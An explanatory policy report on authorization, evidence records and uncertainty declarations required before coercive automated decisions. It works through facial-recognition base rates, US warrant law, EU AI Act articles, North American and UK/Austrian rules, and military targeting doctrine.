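# Authorization, evidence and stated uncertainty before high-impact automated decisions are carried out

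## What must be recorded before a coercive decision takes effect

A coercive decision imposes force, detention, search, surveillance or the loss of a benefit on someone who has not agreed to it. Examples include an arrest, a phone tap, an air strike and a letter stopping a disability payment. Officials have long had to meet some requirement, such as getting a search warrant, before taking the gravest of these decisions. As software has come to do more of the work that leads up to them, lawmakers, police forces and researchers have written or proposed similar requirements for decisions that involve a machine. The versions differ, but all require that before anyone acts, a named official approves the action, someone records the evidence for it, and someone states how likely it is to be a mistake.

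A pre-action requirement is a condition that officials must meet before they may carry out a decision. Researchers have studied whether such requirements change whom the police arrest or whose payments an agency stops, but mostly in settings where no machine was involved.

### The machine's part

An automated system can flag, rank, recommend or act. Live facial recognition flags people by comparing faces passing a camera with a watchlist and alerting officers when a face resembles an entry. Retrospective facial recognition ranks possible matches. According to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, police submit an image from a crime scene, the software lists the most similar faces in a database of custody photographs, and an operator verifies a match and passes it to the investigating officer. A system recommends when its output names an action, such as refusing bail. It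 acts when, for example, it stops a payment and no official looks at the case until the claimant complains.

It can be hard to tell a recommendation from a decision. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), a paper on discrimination by AI systems, explains that UK data protection law treats a decision as solely automated when there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Austrian courts have long asked whether an official keeps "decisive influence" over the result, according to the digital rights group epicenter.works. Under either test, having a person somewhere in the process does not settle whether the decision is automated. Ranking also makes the distinction harder to draw. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report on automated decisions from London's public-sector technology office and the law firm Shoosmiths, observes that profiling is strictly the stage before a decision. That is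 right as a definition, but giving an investigator a single verified face in effect identifies a suspect.

### Four parts of a requirement

The authorising authority is the identified person or body with legal power to approve or refuse the action. Its purpose is to prevent actions that nobody chose, which a signature alone does not achieve. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (Hill, 2026), a conceptual paper about organisations that presents no original data, argues that the approver needs access to the relevant uncertainty and an effective opportunity to alter, limit or refuse the action. *The Axiom of Consent* (2026), a theoretical paper on authorization, points out that a veto gives its holder little real say if nobody can use it before an automated deadline. It also describes a "scope failure", in which someone uses a genuine approval outside the object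 or period it covered. For example, an inspector who approves a man's arrest at a station has not approved a search of his flat the following week.

The evidence record sets out the facts and system outputs on which the decision-maker relied, and is fixed at the time of the decision. This guards against reasons that someone composes afterwards, when the outcome is known and a vague suspicion is easy to remember as a strong one. Each record must concern one decision. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to describe how their software components feed into each other, but *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) notes that such a description doesn't record how the components related on a particular occasion.

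The uncertainty declaration records, before the action, how likely the decision is to be wrong and what is not known. It protects caveats, which tend to be lost as a finding passes from one person to the next, even when nobody makes a mistake. Hill calls this loss "qualification attrition". In his business example, an analyst writes with moderate confidence that one option performs best if demand holds and a supplier remains available, and the board reads that analysis has identified the optimal option.

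The same loss can happen in police work. *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, a release from HMICFRS, the inspectorate of police forces in England and Wales, reports that some less experienced investigators did not understand that they must corroborate a possible face match through further enquiries. A match does not meet the legal requirement for evidence of identification, but about a third of the 779 national police database users in a Home Office survey were wrong or unsure about this, according to Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*. Only 13% of eligible users responded, so the true share could be rather different.

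A declaration's usefulness also depends on its calibration, meaning how closely the stated probabilities match the share of suspicions that prove correct. If officers write "70% likely" on a hundred forms, about seventy of those suspicions should prove correct.

Friction is time, effort or an extra step that designers deliberately add to a procedure before an action can proceed. It is meant to stop people acting on a first impression and to give somebody time to read the record. Delay can itself do harm, so one response is to reserve friction for the decisions that warrant it. *ANASSA* (2026), a proposed architecture for AI agents that work with geographical data, sorts actions into those that policy permits automatically, those it permits with conditions, and those that need a human's authorization. The sorting may depend on the consequences, the uncertainty and any conflict in the evidence.

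### A worked example

The following case is invented. A face-matching system scans 100,000 people on their way into a stadium, of whom 100 are wanted by the police. The system flags 90% of the wanted people and 0.5% of everyone else. That gives 90 true flags, and 0.5% of the other 99,900 people gives about 500 false ones. The officer facing a flagged man wants to know how likely it is that he is wanted:

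P(wanted, given a flag) = true flags ÷ all flags = 90 ÷ (90 + 500) ≈ 15%

So about 85 of every 100 people flagged are the wrong person. A salesman could still truthfully call the system "99.5% accurate", because it correctly ignores 99.5% of the people who are not wanted, and about 99.5% of all its results, flags and non-flags together, are correct. Both figures describe performance over the whole crowd, most of whom no officer will ever approach. A camera that flagged nobody would give the correct result for 99.9% of the crowd.

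The 15% figure depends on how many wanted people are in the crowd. With 10 instead of 100, the same software would produce 9 true flags and 500 false ones, so under 2% of flagged people would be wanted. With 1,000, about 65% would be. An uncertainty declaration that gives only the vendor's error rate is therefore incomplete, because the officer also needs an estimate of how many wanted people are in the crowd.

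Current police systems raise false alerts far less often than this one. In London, the rate is at least a thousand times lower, with the Metropolitan Police reporting false alerts for 0.0003% of more than three million faces, according to BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. But error rates look very different when measured per alert rather than per face. In a Western Australian trial that Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant* discusses, cameras scanned more than 905,000 faces and produced 209 alerts, eight of them wrong. That is 0.0009% of faces but nearly 4% of alerts. British Transport Police scanned over 330,000 faces at London stations and got one alert, which was false, as the campaign group Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) reports. The error rate per face was therefore about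 the same as the Metropolitan Police's, even though every alert was wrong.

A similarity score measures how alike two faces are under a particular method, not the probability that they belong to the same person. People easily confuse the two. Press coverage of one wrongful arrest in Florida, for example, described the match as having "85 percent accuracy" (Biometric Update, *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*).

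Before an arrest at the invented stadium, an officer might complete a form like this one.

| Field | Entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| Action proposed | Arrest of a man at the north gate, on an outstanding burglary warrant |
| Who can approve or refuse | The duty inspector, by name, who took no part in the stop |
| System output relied on | One flag against a watchlist photograph; both images, the similarity score and the threshold attached |
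| Evidence that would stand without the flag | None yet. He gives a name that differs from the one on the warrant |
| Chance that the arrest would be a mistake | On the flag alone, about 85 in 100 |
| What is not known | His true identity; how well the system works in this evening's light |
| Decision, reason and time | Refused at 19:42. Officers to check an identity document first |
| Time of arrest | Blank |

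The fourth row adapts a test from the Eurasia Review article: without the algorithm's suggestion, what reliable, independently obtained evidence still connects the person to the offence? The authorization record specified in *ANASSA* also has fields for the approver's identity, the decision, the time and the evidence viewed. The blank last row matters because a later reader can compare the two times to tell whether the approval came first.

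### Before, during and after

The term "accountability" often covers three arrangements that work at different times. The first is a record made before the action, like the inspector's form, which can stop the arrest. The second is anticipated review, in which the decision-maker acts knowing that an account will be due afterwards. For example, the officer arrests the man at once but expects to justify it in writing by the end of the shift. That expectation can affect the arrest only by making the officer more cautious. The third is an appeal or audit after harm has occurred, which can free the man, compensate him or correct the next decision, but cannot undo the time he has already spent in custody.

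These three arrangements are easy to confuse because one rule can impose them all, and a form that an officer completes at 19:42 may look identical to one he completes at midnight. The distinction matters for evidence. An experiment in which people decide first and explain later tests anticipated review, but it does not directly measure what happens when a supervisor must read the reasons before anything can proceed. Legal safeguards need sorting in the same way. The UK protections for solely automated decisions that *Unequal Uncertainty* lists include a right to contest, which applies only once a decision has been made.

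People will expect a later review only if reviews actually take place. National rules require police forces in England and Wales to audit 1% of their retrospective face-search records. LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* reports that two forces had audited the correct number and ten had audited more. Of the other 31, seven had appointed no auditor, two had auditors without access to the database, and 22 sent in nothing or incomplete information. An officer in one of those 31 forces had little reason to expect that an auditor would look at a given search.

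### How a complete form can still fail

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output when other available evidence contradicts it. Suppose the man at the stadium produces a passport with a different name and a birth date twenty years off. If the inspector looks at the passport but approves the arrest anyway because the system is "99.5% accurate", the inspector has weighed the evidence badly. Following the output when nothing contradicts it is not automation bias and may be sensible.

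Rubber-stamping is approval without a review that could change the result. Here the inspector signs all 590 forms from a desk without reading them, or reads them but has no power to refuse. The FedScoop opinion piece *Just having a ‘human in the loop’ is not AI governance* lists information, expertise, time and institutional support as what reviewers usually lack. The remedy depends on the cause. Better evidence on the form might help an inspector who defers too readily, but not one who never opens it.

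### Judging a requirement by its results

Six outcomes show whether a requirement has helped: the number of actions, the hit rate, wrongful actions, justified actions not taken, delay and displacement. The hit rate is the share of actions that prove right, such as the share of weapon stops in which a weapon is found.

The stadium example gives numbers for most of them. Suppose that, without any requirement, officers arrest all 590 flagged people. The hit rate is 15%, and 500 arrests are wrongful. Now suppose the form requires officers to check an identity document first, and this check clears 480 of the 500 innocent people but also, mistakenly, 10 of the 90 wanted ones. Arrests fall to 100, of which 20 are wrongful, and the hit rate rises to 80%, but officers miss 10 justified arrests. If each check takes ten minutes, the delays add up to about 98 hours, mostly for innocent people stopped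 at a gate. Most readers would probably accept the missed arrests and the delays in exchange for 480 fewer wrongful arrests.

No single measure is enough. A rule so burdensome that officers made only ten arrests, nine of them correct, would have a hit rate of 90% but leave 81 other correctly flagged people unarrested. British police faced this trade-off when they raised the match threshold on the national database after tests found that the database returned more false matches for some demographic groups. Both false and successful matches fell. Police chiefs lowered the threshold again after operational officers complained, according to Biometric Update.

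Lost justified actions are also the hardest outcome to count, because nobody follows up the people whom officers let go. The UK government's table *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025* has columns for faces seen, alerts, incorrect alerts, interventions and arrests, but none for wanted people whom the cameras missed. One deployment at the port of Holyhead covered ten sailings and 2,038 faces. It produced no alerts, so its incorrect alert rate would have been zero whether or not the cameras missed anyone.

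Displacement occurs when the same conduct moves to a category, tool or person that the requirement does not cover. At the stadium, officers might "invite" flagged people to a side room and record no arrest. Displacement can make a falling count look like a success. Detroit police ran 100 facial recognition searches in 2023 and nine in 2025, after a legal settlement in 2024 brought tighter rules, according to Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*. The count alone cannot show how many of the searches no longer run would have led to the right person, or whether detectives found their suspects by other methods that the new rules do not cover.

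## Existing rules that require authorization or reasons before action

The form that the inspector completed at the hypothetical stadium resembles the much older American search warrant. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution (1791) sets out most of the conditions for a warrant in a single sentence. Lawmakers have adopted parts of the warrant system for automated decisions, but rarely all of it.

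### The search warrant

Suppose a detective thinks that a stolen painting is in a particular flat. She writes down the facts that make her think so in a sworn statement, called an affidavit, and takes it to a judge. The judge decides whether the facts amount to probable cause, which the Supreme Court described in *Illinois v. Gates* (1983) as a fair probability of finding evidence of a crime in a particular place. If they do, the judge signs a warrant that names the flat and the painting. Under that warrant, the detective may search only that flat, and only places in it where the painting could fit.

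The Fourth Amendment does not specify who should decide whether to issue a warrant, so the courts settled the question. In *Johnson v. United States* (1948), Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a neutral magistrate should weigh the evidence, because police officers are competing to catch criminals. In *Connally v. Georgia* (1977), the Supreme Court rejected a warrant from a justice of the peace because he earned $5 for each one he issued and nothing for each one he refused. A neutral judge may still not read an application carefully, and judges approve many within minutes.

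A warrant affidavit must include the facts that justify the search. In *Whiteley v. Warden* (1971), the Supreme Court held that police could not make up for an inadequate affidavit with facts the officer had known but not told the magistrate. Under *Franks v. Delaware* (1978), a defendant can defeat a warrant by showing that the affidavit contained a deliberate or reckless falsehood and that the remaining facts don't support a search. Lower courts have applied the same rule to important omissions, so a detective who reports a face match but leaves out a known reason to doubt it could have the evidence excluded. This remedy is available only after the search, and only if someone discovers the omission.

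Probable cause is a standard of likelihood with no numerical threshold. In *Maryland v. Pringle* (2003), police had found cocaine in a car with three men in it, and none of them would say whose it was. The Supreme Court upheld the arrest of one of the men and declined to express probable cause as a percentage. A judge therefore has no figure to compare with the 15% chance that a flagged man at the stadium is really wanted, and no rule requires the officer to calculate that chance.

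Many coercive decisions need no warrant. In the United States, police can search with consent or in an emergency, and they can arrest someone in public on probable cause alone. After an arrest without a warrant, a judge must normally check for probable cause within 48 hours, under *County of Riverside v. McLaughlin* (1991). Someone arrested in public because of a face match may therefore spend up to two days in custody before a judge reviews the evidence.

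If police needed a warrant and didn't get one, a court can exclude what they found from the trial. One exception, from *United States v. Leon* (1984), lets prosecutors use evidence that officers gathered in reasonable reliance on a warrant that later proved invalid. Exclusion also does little for someone the police search by mistake and never charge, who would have to sue instead.

### Live face recognition under the EU AI Act

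The closest modern equivalent to the warrant is in the EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that bans some uses of AI and regulates others as high-risk. The Act has separate rules for live and retrospective face searches ("real-time" and "post" identification) (Verfassungsblog, *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification*, 2024).

Article 5 prohibits police from using real-time systems in publicly accessible places. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes three narrow exceptions, and each member state can choose whether to allow them. They cover searches for missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction; responses to threats of terrorist attack or imminent danger to life; and searches for suspects in certain serious crimes.

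Where a country allows an exception, Article 5(3) requires police to get authorization before each use from a court or an independent administrative authority whose decision is binding. They must submit a reasoned request, according to the article's text on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's website. The authority can approve it only if objective evidence or clear indications show that the use is necessary and proportionate. The European Commission's *Recital 35*, one of the explanatory notes that open the Act, calls for express and specific authorization, so a standing permit to run cameras would not be enough.

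This authorization resembles a warrant, but it approves the use of the cameras rather than any arrest. A judge might properly authorize a live search for a murder suspect at the stadium without hearing about the man the system flags at the north gate. A separate rule in the same article protects him by barring police from taking a decision with an adverse legal effect based solely on the system's output. The Act doesn't specify how much other evidence they need.

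In urgent cases, police can start the search first and request authorization within 24 hours. The recital limits this to situations where asking beforehand was effectively impossible. If the authority refuses, police must stop the search immediately and delete the data and results. Deletion may prevent further use of a match, but it can't undo an arrest officers have already made.

### Searches of recorded images

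The rule for recorded material is weaker than the one in Article 5. Under Article 26(10), police looking for a particular suspect or convicted person must request authorization for the search from a court or an administrative authority. The text on the European Commission's *Article 26* page requires that a court be able to review the administrative authority's decision, but unlike Article 5, it does not require that authority to be independent.

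Police may request authorization up to 48 hours after a search, and they don't have to show that the case was urgent. According to the Commission's summary of the article, police must obtain authorization within 48 hours, but the binding text requires them only to request it by then. A force could therefore search on Monday, arrest on Tuesday and request authorization on Wednesday. If the authority refused, the force would have to stop using the system for that search and delete the associated personal data.

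Under a large exception, police need no authorization to make an initial identification of a potential suspect, provided that they rely on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. If a camera films a burglar whom nobody recognises, the exception would normally cover comparing his face with a database of custody photographs to find out who he might be. It would not normally cover searching a month of railway station recordings for a suspect whom police have already named. Police can therefore run, without authorization, the search that may first bring an uninvolved person under suspicion.

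Some duties apply even to an exempt search. Officers must document every use in the police file, and the force must report its use each year to the data protection and market surveillance authorities. Officers may not run untargeted searches with no link to an offence, a threat or a missing person. As with live systems, they may not base a decision with an adverse legal effect solely on the system's output. The file entry could serve as an evidence record, but the article does not require officers to complete it before they act.

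### Two checkers and a log

Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act requires two trained people with the necessary authority to separately confirm a remote biometric identification match before the organisation using the system acts on it. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* gives this as an example of the Act's more specific rules.

The word "separately" is important. Suppose each checker wrongly confirms one false match in five. If they work independently, both will confirm only one false match in 25. If the second checker sees the first one's answer and simply agrees with it, the second check adds delay and the figure stays at one in five.

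The exception greatly weakens the rule. EU or national law can waive the second check for police, migration, border control and asylum work if lawmakers consider the check disproportionate. These are the settings where a false match is most likely to lead to detention. Under such a waiver, a private company using face recognition at a stadium could face a stricter checking rule than police at the same stadium.

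The logging rules in Article 12 of the Act would help an auditor find out whether the checks took place. High-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page. For remote biometric identification, the text that Mishcon de Reya reproduces requires the logs to show at least when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result. Organisations must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise.

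An auditor could compare the times in such a log with the time of an arrest, but she could not tell from it why the checkers found the match convincing or what other evidence they had. The minimum list also omits the similarity score and the images that produced no match, though a provider could choose to log more.

### Which of these duties apply today

Only the rule on live identification, in Article 5, is in force. Article 5 has applied since 2 February 2025 and became enforceable that August, but the Future of Privacy Forum found that no authority had announced any action over a prohibited practice in the first year.

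The other three articles belong to the part of the Act on high-risk systems, which was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include remote biometric identification and various police uses. For AI in regulated products, the new date is 2 August 2028. Lawmakers said the delay was needed because the technical standards and the national authorities that would enforce the rules were behind schedule.

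A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply is exempt until someone significantly changes its design, although public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A system counts as already on the market if the first unit of its model went on sale before the rules started to apply. A police force could therefore buy a new copy of an old, unchanged system in 2029 and still have until August 2030 to comply.

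The postponement also means that two rules meant to work together take effect at different times. Since 2 August 2026, people have had a right under Article 86 to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk systems. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* points out that the logs that could support such an explanation will not be compulsory until December 2027. Until then, an official can still give an explanation but may have to reconstruct it from whatever records exist.

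In October 2026, a police force in the EU needs approval before it searches a live crowd. The AI Act does not require approval to search last week's footage, though national law or the EU's separate rules on police data may.

### Approving the system instead of the decision

Governments in North America have mostly chosen instead to have officials approve a system once and then use it many times. The main American example is memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued to federal agencies in April 2025 to replace a Biden-era version. The memorandum defines AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. It also lists uses that are presumed to be high-impact, including several in law enforcement and public benefits.

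Before an agency deploys a high-impact system, it must test the system and write an impact assessment covering its purpose, the quality of its data and its likely effects. Once the system is running, the agency must monitor it, train the people who operate it, provide suitable human oversight and give affected people a way to appeal. Agencies had until April 2026 to document that they were following these practices, and they must stop using systems that fall short. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice in writing if following it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The memorandum does not cover national security systems.

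If a federal agency ran the stadium cameras, it would test the software and complete one assessment, and none of the 590 flags would need individual approval. A careful test can expose a bad system before it harms anybody, which an inspector reviewing a single form could not do. But the stadium system was not bad by its vendor's measure. The wrongful arrests happened because officers acted on individual flags without further evidence, and a good test result would not prevent that unless it led to a rule about what officers do after a flag.

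Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has applied to federal departments since 2019, and the government revised it in 2025. It covers administrative decisions, such as those on visas and benefits. A department must complete and publish an algorithmic impact assessment before it puts a system into use. The assessment is a questionnaire whose score places the system at one of four levels, according to how serious and how reversible its effects are. The system may decide alone at the lower two levels, but a human must make the final decision at the upper two.

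That requirement does apply to individual cases. Its weakness is that the department fills in the questionnaire about its own system, and a lower score brings fewer obligations. Publication lets outsiders object to a score that seems too low. The Directive also requires departments to document decisions and explain them to the people affected, but an explanation sent with a refusal letter cannot prevent the refusal.

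The *Accountability* section of Australian government guidance suggests that agencies consider what records they will keep of a decision-maker's reasoning, and what the decision-maker needs to know about the system's capacities and limitations. Because it suggests only that agencies consider these matters, an agency could follow the guidance without keeping the records or informing the decision-maker.

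### The UK loosens two requirements

The UK has recently moved away from such requirements. Under the Data Protection Act 2018, police could not take a significant decision about someone by automated means alone unless a law required or authorised it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose main data protection provisions came into force in February 2026, allows police to take such decisions without meaningful human involvement unless the decision relies on sensitive data, such as ethnicity, health or the biometric data used to identify a person. If it does, police still need legal authority or the person's explicit consent.

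The safeguards apply mainly after the decision. Police must tell the person about it and allow them to respond, contest it and get a human to intervene. Police can withhold all of these safeguards for reasons including public security and the protection of an investigation. If they do, someone must reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. The person may never learn of the decision or its reconsideration.

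The government argued that the old rules were too restrictive for operational policing, partly because notifying suspects of an automated decision could tip them off. That risk is a reasonable ground for delaying the notice, but not by itself for skipping human review beforehand, since an officer can review a file without telling the suspect.

According to Statewatch's *UK government wants to legalise automated police decision-making*, the campaign group Big Brother Watch coordinated a letter to ministers in which more than 30 organisations and experts opposed the change. In the letter, EFF's *Law enforcement use of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the signatories argue that the protection for sensitive data is easy to get round because postcodes can stand in for race, and names or occupations for sex. They also expected police to read "authorised by law" very broadly, because seven forces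 had already relied on a mixture of common law and older statutes to justify live facial recognition. They added that the government had acknowledged, in its own impact assessment, a higher risk of discrimination from automated decisions on grounds such as race, gender and age.

The 2025 Act also ended the duty to log a justification for consulting police records. Section 62 of the 2018 Act had required the log of each consultation in an automated police system to make it possible to establish why someone looked at the data. The log must still make it possible to establish when they looked and, as far as possible, who they were.

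Ministers estimated that removing the duty to record a justification for each search would save the police 1.5 million hours a year, because officers had to type each one by hand. They also argued that the entries did little to expose misuse, since an officer looking up an ex-partner would be unlikely to record the real reason. Opponents in Parliament and digital rights groups replied that the duty was a check on unjustified searches at a time of low trust in the police.

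A recorded reason is useful evidence even if it is false. The government is probably right that a dishonest officer will not admit the real reason, but an investigator can compare an entry such as "burglary enquiry" with the burglary file. If the log contains only a time and a name, the officer can invent an explanation later. Having to give a reason might also make an honest but curious officer hesitate, although neither side offered a test of this. The old duty was only a partial safeguard, because nobody had to approve the reason before the officer saw the record.

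### Austria and "decisive influence"

Austria may soon go further than the UK in ordinary administration. A government bill due for parliamentary debate in autumn 2026 would let authorities issue binding, fully automated decisions. The proposed section 18a would amend the general code of administrative procedure, which covers matters from social assistance to building permits unless a more specific law applies. The main account in English comes from epicenter.works, which is campaigning against the bill.

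The bill leaves the choice of suitable proceedings largely to regulations. Depending on the subject, a federal minister, a state government or one of about 2,092 municipal councils could make that choice. The bill itself does not exclude asylum or social assistance. Its four safeguards are traceability, a testing phase, the ability to intervene and ongoing checks. A person would have two weeks to challenge a decision, and the authority could revoke it on its own initiative for up to two months.

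Austrian courts do not count an automated decision as an act of the state unless an official had "decisive influence" over it. This is potentially a stronger sanction than any in the AI Act, because it goes further than leaving the decision open to challenge. However, the courts developed the test for rule-based programs, which always give the same output for the same input. An official who approves the rules of a tax calculator, for example, has in effect settled every result in advance. Approving a language model does not settle its results in this way, because nobody can work out beforehand what it will write in a given case.

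The four safeguards don't settle whether anyone has decisive influence, since an official who can intervene in a thousand decisions may never do so. Traceability has limits too. In July 2026 an Upper Tribunal judge found that the UK Home Office had refused a woman's asylum claim by citing a policy document that appears never to have existed, and suggested that AI had probably invented it. The refusal included written reasons and a citation, but it seems nobody had checked that the document existed.

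### The rules compared

| Rule | Who authorises | Evidence recorded | Must anyone state the uncertainty? | Main exceptions | If officials skip the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US search warrant | A neutral judge or magistrate, before each search | Sworn affidavit | No figure, but the facts must show probable cause | Consent, emergencies; most public arrests need no warrant | A court may exclude the evidence |
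| AI Act, Article 5(3): live identification | A court or independent authority, before each use | Reasoned request | No | Urgency, with a request within 24 hours | Unlawful use; fines where national law allows them against public bodies |
| AI Act, Article 26(10): recorded images (from December 2027) | A court or administrative authority, on a request before the search or within 48 hours | Entry in the police file | No | First identification of a suspect | As above; after a refusal, police must stop and delete the data |
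| AI Act, Articles 14(5) and 12: two checkers and a log (from December 2027) | Two trained people, before anyone acts on a match | Times, database, matching input, names of checkers | Not for the individual match | Police, migration, border and asylum work, if the law finds the second check disproportionate | Fines, as above |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Agency officials, once for each system | Test results and impact assessment | For the system only | Waivers; national security systems | The agency must stop using the system |
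| Canada's Directive | The department, for each system; a human also decides each case at the upper two levels | Published impact assessment; documented decisions | For the system only | Lower-level systems may decide alone; national security systems | Internal government compliance measures |
| UK 2025 Act: automated police decisions | Nobody, unless sensitive data is involved | No record required before the decision | No | Police can withhold notice and the right to contest, if a human reconsiders | Complaint to the regulator or a court claim |
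| Austria's bill | Nobody in the individual case | Traceability of the system | No | Left to regulations | Unclear; under the courts' existing test, no valid act of the state |

Several of these rules name an authority and most call for some kind of record, but none requires an uncertainty declaration, in which an official states before acting how likely the particular decision is to be wrong. The closest substitutes describe the system as a whole. For example, the AI Act will require providers to declare a system's accuracy in its instructions for use. The stadium vendor's "99.5% accurate" also described the whole system.

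American courts have considered a similar problem involving drug dogs rather than cameras. In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), the US Supreme Court considered whether a dog's alert gave an officer probable cause to search a truck. Florida's highest court had required prosecutors to produce the dog's field record, including how often it had alerted when there were no drugs. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that requirement and held that good performance in training or certification could be enough. It noted that field records can mislead, because an apparent false alert may be a correct response to drugs that someone has since removed, and the records do not include drugs that the dog missed.

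In controlled tests of drug-detection dogs, the trainer decides how many vehicles contain drugs, so an officer cannot tell from even an excellent score how often a roadside alert will be right. Defendants may still challenge a dog's reliability in court under *Harris*, but only after the search.

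## Proposals for armed force, public agencies and AI agents

Few existing rules require officials to justify believing a machine's finding. Danielle Citron (2008), a law professor, proposed such a requirement in *Technological Due Process*, an article about American agencies that use software to decide who gets food stamps, health insurance and other benefits. Later proposals cover police work, air strikes and AI agents, and some would use software to enforce the requirement.

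### Reasons and records in public agencies

Citron worried that programmers can accidentally change a rule when they turn it into code. In Colorado, they had put more than 900 incorrect rules into the state's benefits system. She also thought that officials, including the hearing officers who decide appeals, trusted computer output too readily, so she wanted hearing officers to explain in detail why they relied on an automated finding. If the system found a woman ineligible because it recorded her income as $2,100 a month, for example, the officer would have to cite that figure and say why he preferred it to the pay slips she had brought, not just report the system's conclusion.

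The type of benefit determines whether that explanation comes before payments stop. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court required a hearing before an agency stops welfare payments, so the payments could continue if an officer could not explain the finding. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Court let officials stop disability payments before holding a full hearing. A disabled claimant might therefore wait months without income for the explanation.

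Citron and another law professor, Ryan Calo, later argued in *The Automated Administrative State* (2021) that agencies should adopt automated tools only when the tools strengthen the agencies' legitimacy. Legislatures give agencies power largely because agency staff have expertise, and that reason is weaker if the staff cannot explain their software's decisions.

Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, would extend an agency's records to the whole life of a system, from commissioning and model building, through each decision, to any later investigation. They borrow from administrative law, under which courts review whether an official reached a decision lawfully. If a benefit stopped, a reviewer could see which data the developers used, what the official saw on screen that day and whether earlier claimants had complained of the same error. The exact contents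 of the records would vary with the system and its purpose.

Such records could reveal a fault that affected thousands of claimants but would not be visible in any single file. They are meant to support review, but an agency could keep them all without anyone reading one before a payment stops.

The Policing Project, a centre at New York University School of Law, has written a framework for American state laws on police use of AI. It would make unauthorized use of a covered system unlawful. However, the authorization applies to a system or a type of system, and could come from a state legislature, a city council, a regulator or the police agency itself.

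The framework's rules on human oversight cover conditions on individual uses, and a regulator would choose which conditions suit each system. It could require an officer to check an output before acting on it, for example by confirming a number plate before stopping a car that a plate reader has flagged. Or it could require an outside expert to corroborate the output, such as a forensic examiner who compares two faces independently of the software. The choice should depend on which errors are common, because an officer who rereads the plate will catch a misread digit but not an out-of-date entry in the database of stolen cars.

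The framework drops human oversight where it is neither practicable nor useful, including where human review would make the results less reliable. That is reasonable in principle, but to apply it properly, a regulator would first have to compare results with and without human review.

### The doubt rule in war

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, already sets rules for attackers who are in doubt about a target. Under Article 50, an attacker who is unsure whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one. Article 52 covers places that normally serve civilians, such as homes, schools and places of worship. If an attacker is unsure whether such a place is being used to make an effective contribution to military action, the attacker must presume that it is not.

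The treaty does not specify how much doubt is needed for its rules to apply. When the UK ratified it in 1998, the UK declared that the rule on persons applies only when substantial doubt remains after a commander has assessed the available information, and that the rule does not override the commander's duty to protect their own troops. The United States has never ratified the treaty, but under a 2023 revision of the Pentagon's law-of-war manual, commanders must presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives.

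Under either version, a commander must act on doubt but need not record it. National policies on military AI are no more specific. A 2026 article in The Cove, the Australian Army's website for professional discussion, compares them. The US policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" and the British one for "appropriate human oversight", while 42 states called in September 2025 for "meaningful human control". Australia's defence AI policy of March 2026 requires lawfulness, adherence to values and proportionate controls. None of these phrases specifies what a commander should record before a strike.

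The article describes a commander who receives a target recommendation at 02:47. An ally's model produced it, with a confidence score of 0.94. The commander has 90 seconds to authorise the strike, and the legal officer has 30 of those seconds to give advice.

Like the similarity score of a face match, the 0.94 may not be a probability of being right. Even if it is, the target is one of seven on a list. If all seven had a score of 0.94 and errors were independent, the chance of at least one mistake would be 1 − 0.94⁷, or about 35%. Article 50 gives no figure for how much doubt is too much, and according to the article, published Australian doctrine does not settle how the law applies to such a recommendation.

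### What a commander would have to do

The author of the Cove article suggests five procedures for units to try:

- The operator states the recommendation, the confidence score, the model's identity and the source of the data. The commander acknowledges each item before authorising the strike.
- A named person flags recommendations that rest on suspect data, for example because an ally supplied the data or someone has recently updated the model.
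- A second authority approves strikes above a threshold that the unit sets, such as a certain probability of civilian harm.
- The legal officer asks five questions, including whether the target is lawful on evidence independent of the AI.
- After the strike, the unit reviews a record of the model, the score, the checks and any flag on the data.

The legal officer's question about independent evidence is the most useful of these for the doubt rule, because an honest "no" would be a reason to stop. The flag, by design, would change only the paperwork and the later review, and would not stop a strike. Reading a score aloud ensures that the commander hears it, but not that anyone in the room understands it. Five questions in 30 seconds also leave only six seconds for each question and its answer, though the article allows units to refine the script.

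*How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”* (Küsters and Conradie, 2026), a paper for the think tank Centre for European Policy, calls for new binding EU law because the AI Act excludes military uses. Under this law, nobody could act on an AI-generated target until a minimum review period had passed. The system would have to give a confidence score with each recommendation and show its reasoning to the supervisor, and operators would train to interpret the scores and resist automation bias. The law could also require tamper-proof targeting logs and ban systems whose role in a strike cannot be reconstructed afterwards. Member states would have to report targeting errors to a shared database, much as safety incidents are reported in European aviation.

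The paper doesn't say how long the review period should be, but figures it cites allow a rough estimate of how many reviewers would be needed. It cites a Guardian report that the goal for the US military's Maven targeting system was 1,000 decisions an hour by 2024, or one every 72 seconds for each person, which implies about 20 people. With five minutes for each decision, the same output would take about 83 people. Armies could pay for extra reviewers, but a waiting period doesn't ensure review, because a supervisor could spend the five minutes on something else.

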